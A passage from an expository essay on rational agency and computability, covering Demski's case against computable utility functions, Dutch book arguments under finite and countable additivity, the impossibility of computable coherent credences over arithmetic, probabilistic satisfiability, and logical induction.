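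A bookmaker can exploit an agent that breaks the averaging rule. Suppose the agent assigns "wine or flowers" a desirability of 8. The bookmaker sells it a ticket for 8 that pays the world's utility if the guest brings either one, and refunds the price otherwise. He also buys two tickets from the agent. One costs 10 and pays the world's utility if the guest brings wine, and the other costs 5 and pays it if the guest brings flowers. Each is refunded otherwise. The agent gains 2 if the guest brings wine and loses 3 if the guest brings flowers. The bookmaker then makes ordinary bets at the agent's credences to even out the results. He pays the agent 0.4 for a ticket that pays 2 if there is wine, and charges it 0.9 for one that pays 3 if there are flowers. The agent now loses 0.5 whatever the guest brings. The bookmaker never needs to know how much utility the world contains, as with the utility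 tickets on Demski's button.

The framework also treats tables and chairs the same way as quarks. An agent can assign a desirability to "the children are safe" before it knows any physics, and keep it after learning some. Kosoy, who shares this aim, considers the framework only a hint of a solution. A full theory would explain what language the agent's propositions are in and how the agent revises their desirabilities when it observes something.

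### The button, one day at a time

Pressing Demski's button is worth 10 on any day, and never pressing it is worth −10. Suppose the agent has a credence of ½ × 2⁻ᵗ that the first press comes on day t, which is 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2, and so on. These add up to 1/2, and the other 1/2 is its credence that the button is never pressed.

After n days without a press, the days still to come have a total of ½ × 2⁻ⁿ, while "never" still has ½. The agent's credence that there will be a press is therefore

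½ × 2⁻ⁿ / (½ × 2⁻ⁿ + ½) = 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ).

The agent's probability that the utility is 10 rather than −10 starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/9 after three days. Its expected utility therefore falls from 0 to 10 × 1/9 − 10 × 8/9, or about −7.8. A program can carry out every step exactly, even though it could not compute the utility function on worlds.

Demski notes that an agent with these expectations would press the button immediately. Pressing it on the first day is worth 10, while letting the day pass is worth only −3.3. So it is odd for the agent to have a credence of 1/2 that it will never press the button. The numbers make more sense for an onlooker who cares whether somebody else presses it.

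People often seem to reason about events in this way. A general can see that holding a bridge makes victory more likely without imagining every way the war could end. But a program that plays board games can learn to make similar quick judgements because it can score finished games, and Demski grants that this is a reason to expect a computable utility function. Someone waiting to see whether a button is ever pressed is in a worse position, because no finite number of days can show that it never will be.

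The calculation was easy because we knew what the chances for all the days added up to.

### A button controlled by a random program

Kosoy asks how often an agent could compute all the expectations it needs when its utility function is uncomputable. In her counterexample, coin tosses at the beginning of time generate a random program, one binary digit per toss, until the program is complete. The program then runs, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps.

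We can easily simulate the first n days of this process by tossing the coins and running the program for n steps. We can also calculate the chance of a press on day n. A program that halts after n steps can have read at most n digits, so we could try all 2ⁿ strings of n digits and find the fraction that lead to a press on that day.

But the chance that the button ever goes down is the chance that a random program halts. This number is called Chaitin's constant, or Ω, and no program can compute it. To see why, suppose a program could compute a fraction r within 0.0004 of Ω. We could run all programs side by side and add up the chances of those that had halted, until the total passed r − 0.0004. The programs that had yet to halt could then add less than 0.0008. The coins produce any particular ten-digit program with a chance of 1/1024, or about 0.00098, so a ten-digit program that had not halted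 by then never would. With smaller margins, we could do the same for programs of any length. We would then have a program that decides whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

The agent's expectation of utility remains uncomputable however many days pass without a press. A program can calculate the chance of a press on each particular day, and also Ωₙ, the chance of a press in the first n days. After n days without a press, the chance that there will still be one is (Ω − Ωₙ) / (1 − Ωₙ). Anyone who could compute this for even one value of n could use it to calculate Ω, which is uncomputable.

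### Pricing a press that may never come

Demski answered this kind of difficulty in reply to a different critic. We calculated the chance of a press by adding up the chances for infinitely many days. That relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happening is the sum of their probabilities. Finite additivity requires this only for finite lists. Demski argues that an agent can't enforce countable additivity on its beliefs while working with only finitely many of them, and that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework doesn't require it.

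Let Press be the event that the button goes down on some day. Suppose the agent prices $1 tickets on individual days at their correct chances, and a $1 ticket on Press at p dollars. If p is less than Ω, then Ωₙ exceeds p for some n. The bookmaker buys the Press ticket from the agent for p and sells the agent $1 tickets on each of the first n days for a total of Ωₙ. If the button goes down on one of those days, the payouts cancel. If it goes down later, the agent also has to pay out $1. The agent always loses at least Ωₙ − p. Setting p to the sum of the chances computed so far doesn't prevent this, because a bookmaker who adds up a few more can still exploit the agent.

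If p is between Ω and 1, no finite set of bets guarantees the agent a loss. Any finite set involves days only up to some day n, so we need to consider only a press on each of the first n days, a later press, and no press at all. The agent's prices imply credences of p − Ωₙ in a later press and 1 − p in no press. Neither is negative, and together with the credences for the first n days they add up to 1. These credences are therefore probabilities, and the converse Dutch book theorem rules out a guaranteed loss. The agent can set p to any computable number greater than Ω and no greater than 1, including 1 itself. Every event built from finite histories and Press then has a computable price.

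This answers Kosoy's objection for these events, but it has a drawback. The drawback is easiest to see with the original button, where the chances of a first press on each day add up to 1/2. The agents below agree on all of those chances and disagree only about the chance of Press, and no finite set of bets can exploit any of them.

| Days without a press | Credence in Press, starting at 1/2 | Expectation | Credence in Press, starting at 3/4 | Expectation | Credence in Press, starting at 1 | Expectation |
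|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −3.3 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.11 | −7.8 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.001 | −9.98 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |

The agent that starts at 3/4 never falls below 1/2, and the agent that starts at 1 stays certain that the button will go down, no matter how long it waits. With Kosoy's random program, an agent that chooses 1 is certain that the program will halt, although it has a real chance of running forever.

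This certainty can also lead to bad choices. If pressing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n, an agent that is certain it will press one day always expects more from waiting, so it never presses and gets −10. No observation contradicts its belief that it will eventually press.

The answer also fails if the agent prices a few more events. Suppose the coin flips are certain to produce a complete program, and the agent will bet on which program it is, at prices equal to the programs' chances. The programs that never halt then have a total chance of 1 − Ω. If p is greater than Ω, some finite list of these programs has a total chance of more than 1 − p. The bookmaker sells the agent the Press ticket and a ticket on each program in the list. He collects more than $1 and pays out at most $1, because only one program runs and the button never goes down if that program is on the list. Since prices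 below Ω are also exploitable, the only coherent price is Ω, which no program can compute. Finite additivity therefore helps the agent only if the agent doesn't also price bets on which program controls the button.

A defender could reply that the bookmaker has to know that the programs on his list run forever, and that no program can list all such programs. If the agent doesn't know that a program runs forever, it may think that the program could be running and the button could still go down. From the agent's point of view, the bets then don't guarantee a loss. But this reply weakens the standard of coherence, because the standard would no longer count every logically certain loss.

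### Infinite sets of bets and Bolker's theorem

Mathematicians and philosophers disagreed about countable additivity long before anyone applied it to this button. According to *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle*, Andrei Kolmogorov, who formulated the standard axioms of probability, offered his equivalent of the rule only as an "expedient" for dealing with infinite collections of events. De Finetti's and Savage's theories do not assume the rule.

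A bookmaker who could place infinitely many bets would exploit the agent that starts at 3/4. He would sell the agent the Press ticket for 75 cents and buy from it a ticket on each day, for 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, which adds up to 50 cents. The payouts always cancel, so the agent loses 25 cents. Howson, in *Beyond Finite Additivity*, notes that if only a finite sum changes hands, agents that obey the other rules are safe from such books exactly when they also obey countable additivity. De Finetti thought this argument begged the question, because it assumes the price of an infinite package is the sum of the prices of its parts. Jeffrey (2004), in *Subjective Probability*, nevertheless includes a Dutch book argument for countable additivity.

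De Finetti's restriction to finite sets of bets protects the agent from the bookmaker, but it may not protect the agent from Armendt's charge of giving two values to the same thing. A set of tickets, one for each day, pays exactly what the Press ticket pays, yet the agent would sell the separate tickets for 50 cents in total and pay 75 cents for the Press ticket. De Finetti can answer that the agent has priced each day's ticket but never the infinite package. This answer is reasonable for an agent that can consider only finitely many tickets, but weaker for one that has noticed that the package and the Press ticket are equivalent.

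Demski is right that the averaging rule doesn't require countable additivity, since it concerns two events at a time and extends only to finite lists. Bolker's theorem, by contrast, shows that an agent's preferences between events fit some probability and desirability if certain conditions hold. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and "A or B" must rank between A and B unless the agent ranks them equally. The preferences must also satisfy the impartiality condition, which provides a test for whether two equally desirable events are equally probable. They must be continuous, and the algebra of events must be complete and atomless. The requirements on continuity and the algebra are a problem for the proposed way out.

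Continuity means that if a series of events closes in on some event, anything the agent strictly prefers to that event must eventually be better than the events in the series. The agent that starts at 3/4 violates this condition. As n grows, "no press in the first n days" closes in on "no press ever", which is worth −10. The agent prefers the event "a press on day 2, or no press ever", which is worth −3.3. But "no press in the first n days" is worth more than 0 for every n, so the event worth −3.3 never becomes better than it. *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms* uses a similar condition, monotone continuity, to derive countably additive probabilities from comparisons of how likely events are.

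In a complete algebra, every set of events, even an infinite one, has a least event that all of them imply. For Kosoy's process, the algebra must contain such an event for the presses on individual days, and continuity gives it a probability of exactly Ω. An infinite complete algebra also has more events than any language has sentences, so no program could name them all. Demski can still justify the averaging rule with finite sets of bets, but he then can't use Bolker's theorem, as it stands, to show that the agent's preferences require the rule.

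Even when the theorem applies, preferences between events don't determine a single set of expectations. The agent with credence 1/2 in Press values a press at 10 and no press at −10. Another agent has credence 3/4 in Press and values a press at 6⅔ and no press at −20. The two agents rank every event in the same order if the second agent's credence in a first press on each day is one and a half times the first agent's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Joyce doesn't mind this, because he doubts that reasonable conditions on preferences should determine a person's beliefs. Adding conditions on comparisons of likelihood would restore a unique answer, as would having the agent rank conditional statements too. The prices in a Dutch book argument also provide more information than the ranking does.

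### Turning expectations back into a utility function

A utility function on worlds easily gives us the desirability of an event, which is the average utility of the worlds where it happens, weighted by their probabilities. Demski has heard that the reverse conversion is possible, but only with ultrafilters, and says he hasn't found the construction.

An ultrafilter labels every event in the algebra true or false, so that any finite number of the labels could be correct together. It is the nearest thing to a world that we can build from events alone. For the algebra built from finite histories and Press, we can list all the ultrafilters: one for each day on which the first press could happen, one for no press ever, and one in which Press is true but the button isn't pressed on day 1, day 2 or any other day. Any finite number of the labels in this last ultrafilter could be correct together,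 because the press might come after the last day they mention.

The extra ultrafilter accounts for the missing probability. The agent that starts at 3/4 gives probability 1/2 to a press on some ordinary day, 1/4 to the button never being pressed, and 1/4 to the impossible world in which the button is pressed but not on any day. If we assign that world a utility of 10, we can calculate all the agent's expectations as ordinary averages over worlds, and countable additivity holds again. *Finitely additive measures on Boolean algebras* (2025) studies how averages based on finitely additive probabilities relate in general to ordinary integrals over the space of ultrafilters.

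The utility function on this enlarged set of worlds is computable, because a program only has to read the verdict on Press. Demski considers a format for describing worlds that gives this verdict first and then lists the days. He objects that the format allows a "yes" followed by zeros forever, which matches no real world, and he challenges a critic to find a format without this problem.

No such description exists if a program must also be able to read from it whether the press came on any given day. Suppose every endless string of digits described a real world. A program could read whether Press is true, stop if it is not, and otherwise search through the days until it found the press. This program would always halt. But a program that halts on every endless string of digits never reads more than some fixed number of digits, so it could find only finitely many different days. This contradicts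 the assumption that the press may come on any day. A computable utility function for the button therefore requires allowing for a press that happens on no day. Demski compares the belief that one will eventually stop procrastinating, when one never will, to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number but don't contradict the usual axioms of arithmetic.

Converting expectations into a utility function doesn't always make the function computable. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if the first heads comes on an even-numbered toss and 0 otherwise. The expected utility is 1/3 at the start, 2/3 after one tails, 1/3 after two, and so on. A program can calculate it for any event that finitely many tosses settle. The ultrafilters for these events are the endless sequences of tosses, with no extra worlds. But after any number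 of tails, the utility still depends on which later toss produces the first heads, so the utility function isn't continuous and no program can compute it.

This example supports Demski's claim, which he says he hasn't shown in detail, that computable expectations needn't come from a computable utility function. A defender of computable utility can point out that a program searching for the first heads fails only if the coin lands tails forever, which has probability 0. With the original button, the corresponding search fails with probability 1/2, so the failure is harder to ignore.

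In the discussion of his essay, Demski concedes that he didn't make a very good case against utility functions, and thinks he showed only that there may be a more useful alternative to one particular view that includes them. He also says he combined three points into a "false dichotomy": that we can define beliefs on events, that we can define utility on events, and that uncomputable utility functions then seem less strange. Someone could accept worlds and a utility function on them, but require only the expectations to be computable. Demski agrees that realistic computing limits make both frameworks implausible insofar as they involve infinitely large representations, though he still thinks short propositions suit a limited agent better than complete worlds. He adds that complicated initial credences can make expectations extremely difficult to calculate, even when every expectation is computable.

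## Why no computing agent can be fully coherent

With Kosoy's random program, no program could compute the price for one unusual event. Ordinary arithmetic causes the same problem on a much larger scale. The rules of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however hard it is to recognise. A ten-page formula that is true in every possible case may be much harder to recognise as true than "It will rain or it won't", but an agent with a credence of 0.9 in it is still exploitable. Philosophers call the ability to recognise every logical truth logical omniscience.

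### Provable and refutable sentences

A program can have coherent credences even though no program can decide which sentences are logical truths. A coherent agent must be certain of every logical truth, but it may be certain of other statements too, so it doesn't have to tell them apart. Suppose an agent is certain that exactly one thing exists, and that this thing isn't red, round or anything else. A program can easily work out whether any given sentence is true in that tiny world. If the agent's credence is 1 in the sentences true in that world and 0 in the others, its credences are both computable and coherent, but it is wrongly certain that there aren't two numbers.

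An agent that accepts arithmetic cannot avoid the problem this way. The standard axioms for the whole numbers are known as Peano arithmetic. A sentence is provable if it follows from these axioms, and refutable if its negation does. A coherent agent that is certain of the axioms has credence 1 in every provable sentence and 0 in every refutable one. Its credences in sentences that are neither provable nor refutable can lie between 0 and 1.

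Suppose a program could compute these credences. We could then write a second program that computes each sentence's credence to within 0.1 and prints "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It would always halt, printing "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one. No program can do this. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, cites the logician Raymond Smullyan for this result.

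To prove it, suppose Sorter exists and use it to build another program, Reverser. Reverser takes the code of any program p and forms the sentence "p, given its own code, halts and prints 'yes'". We can write this as a sentence about whole numbers by numbering programs and the steps of their calculations. Reverser runs Sorter on the sentence and prints the opposite answer. Sorter always halts, so Reverser does too.

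Now give Reverser its own code, so that the sentence states that Reverser will print "yes". If Reverser prints "yes", we can turn the record of its calculation into a proof of the sentence. Sorter must then print "yes", so Reverser prints "no". If Reverser prints "no", we can turn the record into a disproof of the sentence. Sorter must then print "no", so Reverser prints "yes". Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Sorter cannot exist.

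The proof also rules out a program whose credence is at least 0.7 in every provable sentence and at most 0.3 in every refutable one. It still works if the agent is uncertain of the axioms. A finite set of them is enough to verify any finished calculation, and a coherent agent with any positive credence in that set has credence 1, conditional on it, in whatever those axioms prove. If the agent's credences were computable, we could use the conditional ones to build Sorter. A computable agent can therefore be coherent about such sentences only if it is certain that basic arithmetic is false.

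Declining some bets does not help either. Imamura shows that no program that always halts can be right about every provable and every refutable sentence, even if it may abstain on all the others. A program that may run forever can do this by searching for a proof and a refutation side by side, quoting a price of 1 if it finds a proof and 0 if it finds a refutation, but it will never quote a price for a sentence that the axioms leave open. Weaker theories avoid the problem. For example, a program can decide every sentence about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication.

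It is even harder to be certain of every truth of arithmetic, including those the axioms cannot prove. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's hope for a "learning machine" that would assign probabilities in a language rich enough for all of science. They examine a 1982 framework in which every arithmetical truth has probability 1, and prove that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. If one could, an arithmetical formula could also pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, as those with probability 1, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. When Mercier and colleagues require certainty only in what the axioms prove, some suitable probabilities are definable, but none are computable. *Logical Induction* (2016) shows that a program can still approach coherent credences by revising its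 prices as it finds proofs.

### Coherence for a finite list of sentences

Real agents consider only finitely many sentences. If these are built from basic statements with "and", "or" and "not", a program can always decide whether the agent's credences in them are coherent, a problem computer scientists call probabilistic satisfiability. The program lists every combination of truth and falsehood for the basic statements, then checks whether some assignment of probabilities to those combinations produces the agent's credences.

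*Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) repeats a small example from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. We can fill it in with an agent that has a credence of 0.8 that the train will be late, 0.3 that Ann will miss her meeting, and 0.6 that if the train is late, she will miss it. Logicians count the last sentence as false only if the train is late and Ann still makes the meeting, so the agent's credence in that combination must be 0.4. This leaves 0.4 of the 0.8 for the train being late and Ann missing the meeting. But the agent's credence that she will miss it at all is only 0.3, so its credences are incoherent. To be coherent with the other two, its credence in the "if" sentence would have to be between 0.3 and 0.5.

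A bookmaker can exploit the agent by selling it $1 tickets on "late" and on the "if" sentence for a total of $1.40, and buying a ticket on "misses" from it for 30 cents. The agent is then down $1.10 before any tickets pay out.

| What happens | "Late" ticket | "If" ticket | "Misses" ticket, which the agent sold | Agent's overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late, and Ann misses the meeting | $1 | $1 | −$1 | −$0.10 |
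| Late, but Ann makes it | $1 | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |
| On time, but Ann misses it | $0 | $1 | −$1 | −$1.10 |
| On time, and Ann makes it | $0 | $1 | $0 | −$0.10 |

With a hundred basic statements, there are 2¹⁰⁰ unknown probabilities to find, one for each combination. But Georgakopoulos and colleagues note that if credences in m sentences are coherent, we can reproduce them by giving positive probability to at most m + 1 combinations. For 200 sentences, someone who had the right 201 combinations could quickly show that the credences were coherent, but finding those combinations is difficult.

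NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove that probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and that a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Part of the difficulty comes from ordinary logic. If the agent has credence 1 in every sentence on its list, it is coherent only if the sentences can all be true together, and checking this is NP-complete. Intermediate credences can also make an easy problem hard. Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove this with a problem about colouring networks, which we can restate in terms of exams. A school must hold each exam in the morning, afternoon or evening, and two exams that share a student cannot be in the same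 slot. For each exam, an agent has a credence of 1/3 in each slot. It is certain that no exam is in two slots and that no two exams clash.

Each of these sentences involves at most two basic statements, and a program can quickly check whether sentences this short can all be true together. Yet the agent's credences are coherent exactly when the school has a workable timetable. If they are coherent, the three credences for each exam add up to 1, so every combination with positive probability must put every exam in exactly one slot without a clash. Conversely, if there is a workable timetable, we can get a second by moving every exam to the next slot, with evening exams moving to the morning, and a third by doing the same again. Giving each of the three timetables a probability of 1/3 produces the agent's credences. Checking the agent's coherence is therefore as hard as deciding whether a workable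 timetable exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

It can also be hard to show that credences are incoherent. To prove that a set of bets is a Dutch book, a bookmaker has to find the combination of truth values in which the agent does best and show that the agent loses even then. Georgakopoulos and colleagues test coherence with a method that repeatedly proposes bets, looks for the agent's best case and adjusts the bets. The method takes polynomial time in some special cases, such as when every sentence involves at most two basic statements and the connections between statements never form a loop.

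Loosening the rules of probability does not necessarily make consistency easier to check. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo found in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities* (1988) that checking consistency in their logic is NP-complete. It is still NP-complete when they replace probabilities with Dempster-Shafer belief functions, which need not be additive.

### A bookmaker with more computing time

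The proof about Sorter and Reverser also shows how to exploit any computing agent that quotes a fixed price for every sentence of arithmetic. A bookmaker who has the agent's code writes a new version of Reverser that uses the code to estimate, to within 10 cents, the agent's price for a $1 ticket on the sentence "Reverser prints 'yes'". Reverser then prints "no" if the estimate is above 50 cents and "yes" otherwise.

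If Reverser prints "no", the ticket is worthless and the agent's price is at least 40 cents, so the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket. If Reverser prints "yes", the ticket is worth $1 and the agent's price is at most 60 cents, so the bookmaker buys a ticket from the agent. Either way, he gains at least 40 cents. The agent can't prevent this by thinking longer before it sets a price, because Reverser waits for the price before printing anything. The bookmaker only has to compute for a little longer than the agent did.

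This weakness alone doesn't seem enough to make an agent irrational, since every program that quotes such prices shares it, including any the bookmaker might use to set his own. In the usual Dutch book, the bookmaker knows nothing about the world that the agent doesn't. Here, he knows the result of a calculation the agent hasn't done, which gives him an advantage like that of a gambler who hears a race result early. A defender of the standard argument can reply that the race result is new evidence, whereas the result of the calculation follows from what the agent already accepts.

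The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case for that defender. Someone knows that a sentence is either a logical truth or a contradiction, but has no idea which. A credence of 0.5 seems right, but it exposes them to a sure loss on some bet on the sentence. Guessing 0 or 1 gives them a chance of avoiding that loss. If they had to post odds, they might do better to guess, but their evidence would not justify certainty. It is also unclear whether such a person is inconsistent in Armendt's sense. Someone who doubts Fermat's Last Theorem because they haven't heard of its proof need not give two values to the same thing.

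One response is to keep logical omniscience as an ideal. Nobody can make all their beliefs consistent, but we still consider a contradiction among them a flaw, and we could treat incoherent credences the same way. The rules would then describe perfect reasoning, and we would not blame an agent for falling short of them. This view is reasonable, but it offers little guidance to an agent that must bet before it has finished calculating. The Stanford article raises the possibility that coherence is one ideal among several, and that an agent may be rational if it manages its opinions as well as its goals and limits allow.

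In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking considers a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. The standard theory requires them to calculate the digit, even if this costs more than they could win. Hacking proposes that an agent must be certain of a logical truth only when the agent knows that it is one. Later philosophers have expressed a similar idea by counting a loss as sure only if it occurs in every case that the agent has not ruled out.

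Suppose the agent has not ruled out any of the ten possible values of a digit of π. Credences of 0.1 in each are acceptable, although a bookmaker who had calculated the digit could win money from the agent. But if the agent had a credence of 0.2 in each even digit and 0.1 in each odd one, its credences would add up to 1.5. A bookmaker who knew no more about π than the agent could sell it ten tickets, each paying $1 if its digit is correct, for a total of $1.50 and pay out only $1.

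Hacking's proposal makes the requirement realistic, but perhaps too easy to meet. An agent may be certain of a statement and certain that it implies another, yet have a low credence in the second because it has never drawn the inference. If we say that the agent knows whatever follows from what it knows, we bring back logical omniscience, but if we don't, a lazy agent faces fewer demands than a careful one. We therefore need to say which inferences the agent has made.

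### Relative coherence

Demski tried to do this by limiting the bookmaker to what the agent has already proved. His agent has a program that takes a set of sentences and searches for a contradiction among them for a fixed time. The agent keeps a record of the results, and its credences are relatively coherent if they meet three conditions:

- Every credence is between 0 and 1.
- If the program has found a contradiction in "not φ", the agent has credence 1 in φ.
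- If the program has found that φ and ψ contradict each other, the agent's credence in "φ or ψ" is the sum of its credences in φ and ψ.

A bookmaker who has only the agent's record can exploit a violation of these rules. Demski asks whether the rules prevent every Dutch book of this kind. As they stand, they do not. Suppose the program has found that three sentences cannot all be true, but has found no contradiction in any one or two of them. The rules allow a credence of 0.9 in each. The bookmaker can sell the agent a $1 ticket on each for a total of $2.70, and at most two will pay. Demski noticed that his rules apply only to one or two sentences at a time, whereas the program can find contradictions in larger sets. A stronger rule would cover those sets, but checking a long record against it could be as hard as the exam problem.

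He also wanted to know how credences should change as the search continues. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in a conjecture, and thinks the next hour of searching has a 1/4 chance of refuting the conjecture and no chance of proving it. If the hour passes without a refutation, that is evidence for the conjecture, and the agent's credence should rise to 0.8, because ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 0.8 = 0.6.

To justify this with bets, Demski adds sentences that describe the results of the search and requires the agent to conditionalize on them. The bookmaker must be able to observe the results and settle bets on those sentences, which gives him more power than the agent's existing record does. Demski admits that he allows this only because the argument then works and agents can apparently still meet the requirement. Even then, Demski can derive the averaging rule used in the example only when the agent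 has already proved that the possible results exclude each other and cover every case. He also doesn't show that any credences satisfy both the rules for a fixed record and the rule for changing it. He tried to construct some and found it more complicated than he had hoped.

### Bets that never pay out

Dutch book arguments also assume that somebody eventually settles every bet. But mathematicians may never prove or refute a conjecture, and they cannot do so from axioms that leave it open. Suppose a ticket pays $1 only when somebody proves the sentence on it. An agent might reasonably pay 30 cents for a ticket on a conjecture and 40 cents for one on its negation, because there is a chance that neither will ever pay.

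This breaks half of the argument for additivity. Let φ and ψ be incompatible. The bookmaker's usual trades still work if the agent's price for "φ or ψ" is lower than the sum of its prices for φ and ψ, because the combined ticket pays whenever a separate one does. But if the price for "φ or ψ" is higher than the sum, the opposite trades do not guarantee a loss. Somebody might prove "φ or ψ" without proving either part, in which case the agent collects $1 on the combined ticket and pays nothing on the others. The bets therefore support only an inequality:

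P(φ) + P(ψ) ≤ P(φ or ψ).

In the example, "the conjecture is true or it isn't" can be proved immediately, so its ticket is worth $1, while the two separate tickets together cost only 70 cents.

In *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, Weatherson (2001) keeps additivity by changing when the combined ticket pays. A ticket on "A or B" wins only when a ticket on A or a ticket on B wins. A ticket on "the conjecture is true or it isn't" then costs 70 cents and pays nothing until somebody settles the conjecture. This matches intuitionistic logic, in which asserting "A or B" requires grounds for asserting one of the two, so "A or not A" is not a logical truth. Weatherson also gives an example from outside mathematics: we may never find out whether O. J. Simpson murdered his wife, so somebody could sensibly pay less than 50 cents for each side of that bet, even if the winning ticket also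 paid interest.

Weatherson requires credence 1 in the truths of intuitionistic logic and 0 in its contradictions. If A implies B, the credence in A must not exceed the credence in B. His version of additivity is

P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

A ticket on A and a ticket on B together always pay the same as a ticket on "A or B" and a ticket on "A and B". Both pairs pay nothing if neither A nor B is known, $1 if only one is known, and $2 if both are known. An agent that values the pairs differently therefore makes a mistake. Weatherson proves that an agent obeys all his rules if and only if it never values one set of tickets above another that is guaranteed to pay at least as much. He assumes that the value of a set is the sum of the values of its tickets, which he admits is unrealistic.

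His rules suit bets that may never settle, but they do not reduce the amount of calculation. He assumes that bettors are proficient in logic, so an agent that is certain of arithmetic still has to recognise everything that follows from it intuitionistically. The proof about Sorter works here too, because intuitionistic arithmetic can also verify any finished calculation. The bookmaker who has the agent's code holds a ticket that always settles, because Reverser always halts. He can collect his 40 cents as soon as he has computed for slightly longer than the agent.

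## The view that only efficiently findable losses matter

If a program quotes a fixed price for every sentence of arithmetic, a bookmaker who has its code and slightly more computing time can win money from it. If every such loss showed irrationality, no such program could be rational. We could instead count only the losses that a bookmaker with limited computing power could find. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this idea in *Logical Induction*. They present their standard as a weakened ban on Dutch books and prove that a program can meet it.

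### Limits on the agent and limits on the bookmaker

The table below covers agents that price every sentence of arithmetic and bookmakers who bet against them day after day. An agent fails if some bookmaker of the given kind can be sure of winning an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

| How the agent sets its prices | Bookmakers it faces | Can it avoid these losses? |
|---|---|---|
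| With unlimited computing | Unlimited | Yes, by obeying all the rules of probability |
| With any program that halts | Any program that halts | No, because a bookmaker can run the agent's program before betting |
| With any program that halts | Polynomial-time programs | Yes, by logical induction |
| With a polynomial-time program | Polynomial-time programs | No, because a bookmaker can use a larger polynomial and still run the agent's program first |
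| With a polynomial-time program | Programs limited to a smaller polynomial, such as n² | Perhaps, since running the agent's program may take them too long |

In the fourth row, an efficient agent loses to efficient opponents, which may be surprising because the match seems fair. To see why, suppose the agent's program sets the prices for day n in at most n³ steps. We can adapt Reverser so that on day n it reads the agent's price for a $1 ticket on "Reverser prints 'yes' on day n", then prints whichever answer makes that price wrong by at least 50 cents.

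A trader (a program that bets against the agent's published prices) can run Reverser before it bets. This takes slightly more than n³ steps, so a trader allowed n⁴ steps can do it and still run in polynomial time. The output determines whether the trader buys or sells the ticket. The trader waits for someone to prove the result of each bet before it makes the next, so it never has more than $1 at risk. Every finished calculation has a proof, so the trader wins at least 50 cents infinitely many times.

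The same argument works for any other polynomial. It uses the construction behind the time hierarchy theorem, a standard result that programs can solve more problems when they have enough extra time. An agent can therefore be safe from all polynomial-time traders only if it takes longer than polynomial time to set its prices.

### Daily prices and slow proofs

In logical induction, the agent publishes a price between $0 and $1 each day for a ticket on every sentence. Meanwhile, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences that the agent can see. For example, by day n the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The agent tries to set good prices for sentences long before the prover reaches them.

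Each trader must write its order for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. The order is a formula that gives the number of tickets to buy or sell at each possible set of prices. For example, a trader might compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, buy the cheaper ticket and sell the more expensive one, trading more tickets when the gap is wider. It can profit from the gap without using the sentence's meaning.

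The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices cannot cause a jump in the order. The sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" makes its own price wrong, just as Reverser does. A trader that buys one ticket if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise gains at every price. A continuous trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must do nothing at some price in between. In effect, it can observe prices only with slight imprecision.

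We also need to value tickets that may never pay out. A plausible world on a given day is any way of labelling the sentences true or false that fits the proofs so far and the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a trader buys ten tickets on one sentence at 20 cents each and ten on another at 30 cents each, and the prover then shows that at least one of the sentences is true. The trader has spent $5 and holds tickets worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so it is at least $5 ahead even if nobody ever proves either sentence.

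A trader exploits the agent if, across all days and plausible worlds, there is a limit to the trader's net loss but no limit to its net gain. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits. For example, suppose an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and the prover takes 30 days to prove it. A trader that buys one ticket a day risks at most $15, then gains 50 cents a day forever.

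This definition also counts losses that aren't certain, because a trader only has to be ahead in some plausible world. Suppose the axioms leave open an endless list of unrelated sentences, and an agent treats them as tosses of a fair coin. It always prices the first at 50 cents, "the first two are both true" at 25 cents, and so on. These prices are coherent. But a trader can spend $1 on two tickets on the first sentence, sell them the next day to buy four tickets on the first two, then exchange those for eight tickets on the first three, and so on. It never risks more than $1, and on day n its tickets would be worth 2ⁿ dollars if the first n sentences were all true. No proof ever rules this out, so the trader counts as exploiting the agent, even if the tickets are in fact worthless.

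A logical inductor avoids this trap because its long-run price for "all of these are true" never falls below some fixed positive amount, however many of the sentences we include. It must therefore keep assigning some probability to simple patterns. This requirement is sensible for an agent that learns, but de Finetti's argument doesn't support it, because the agent with the coin-toss prices faces no sure loss.

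### Budgets, the pool of traders and the day's prices

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* sets prices by simulating the traders. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program if it takes more steps than its polynomial allows. The resulting list includes every polynomial-time trader. The nth trader on the list may trade from day n.

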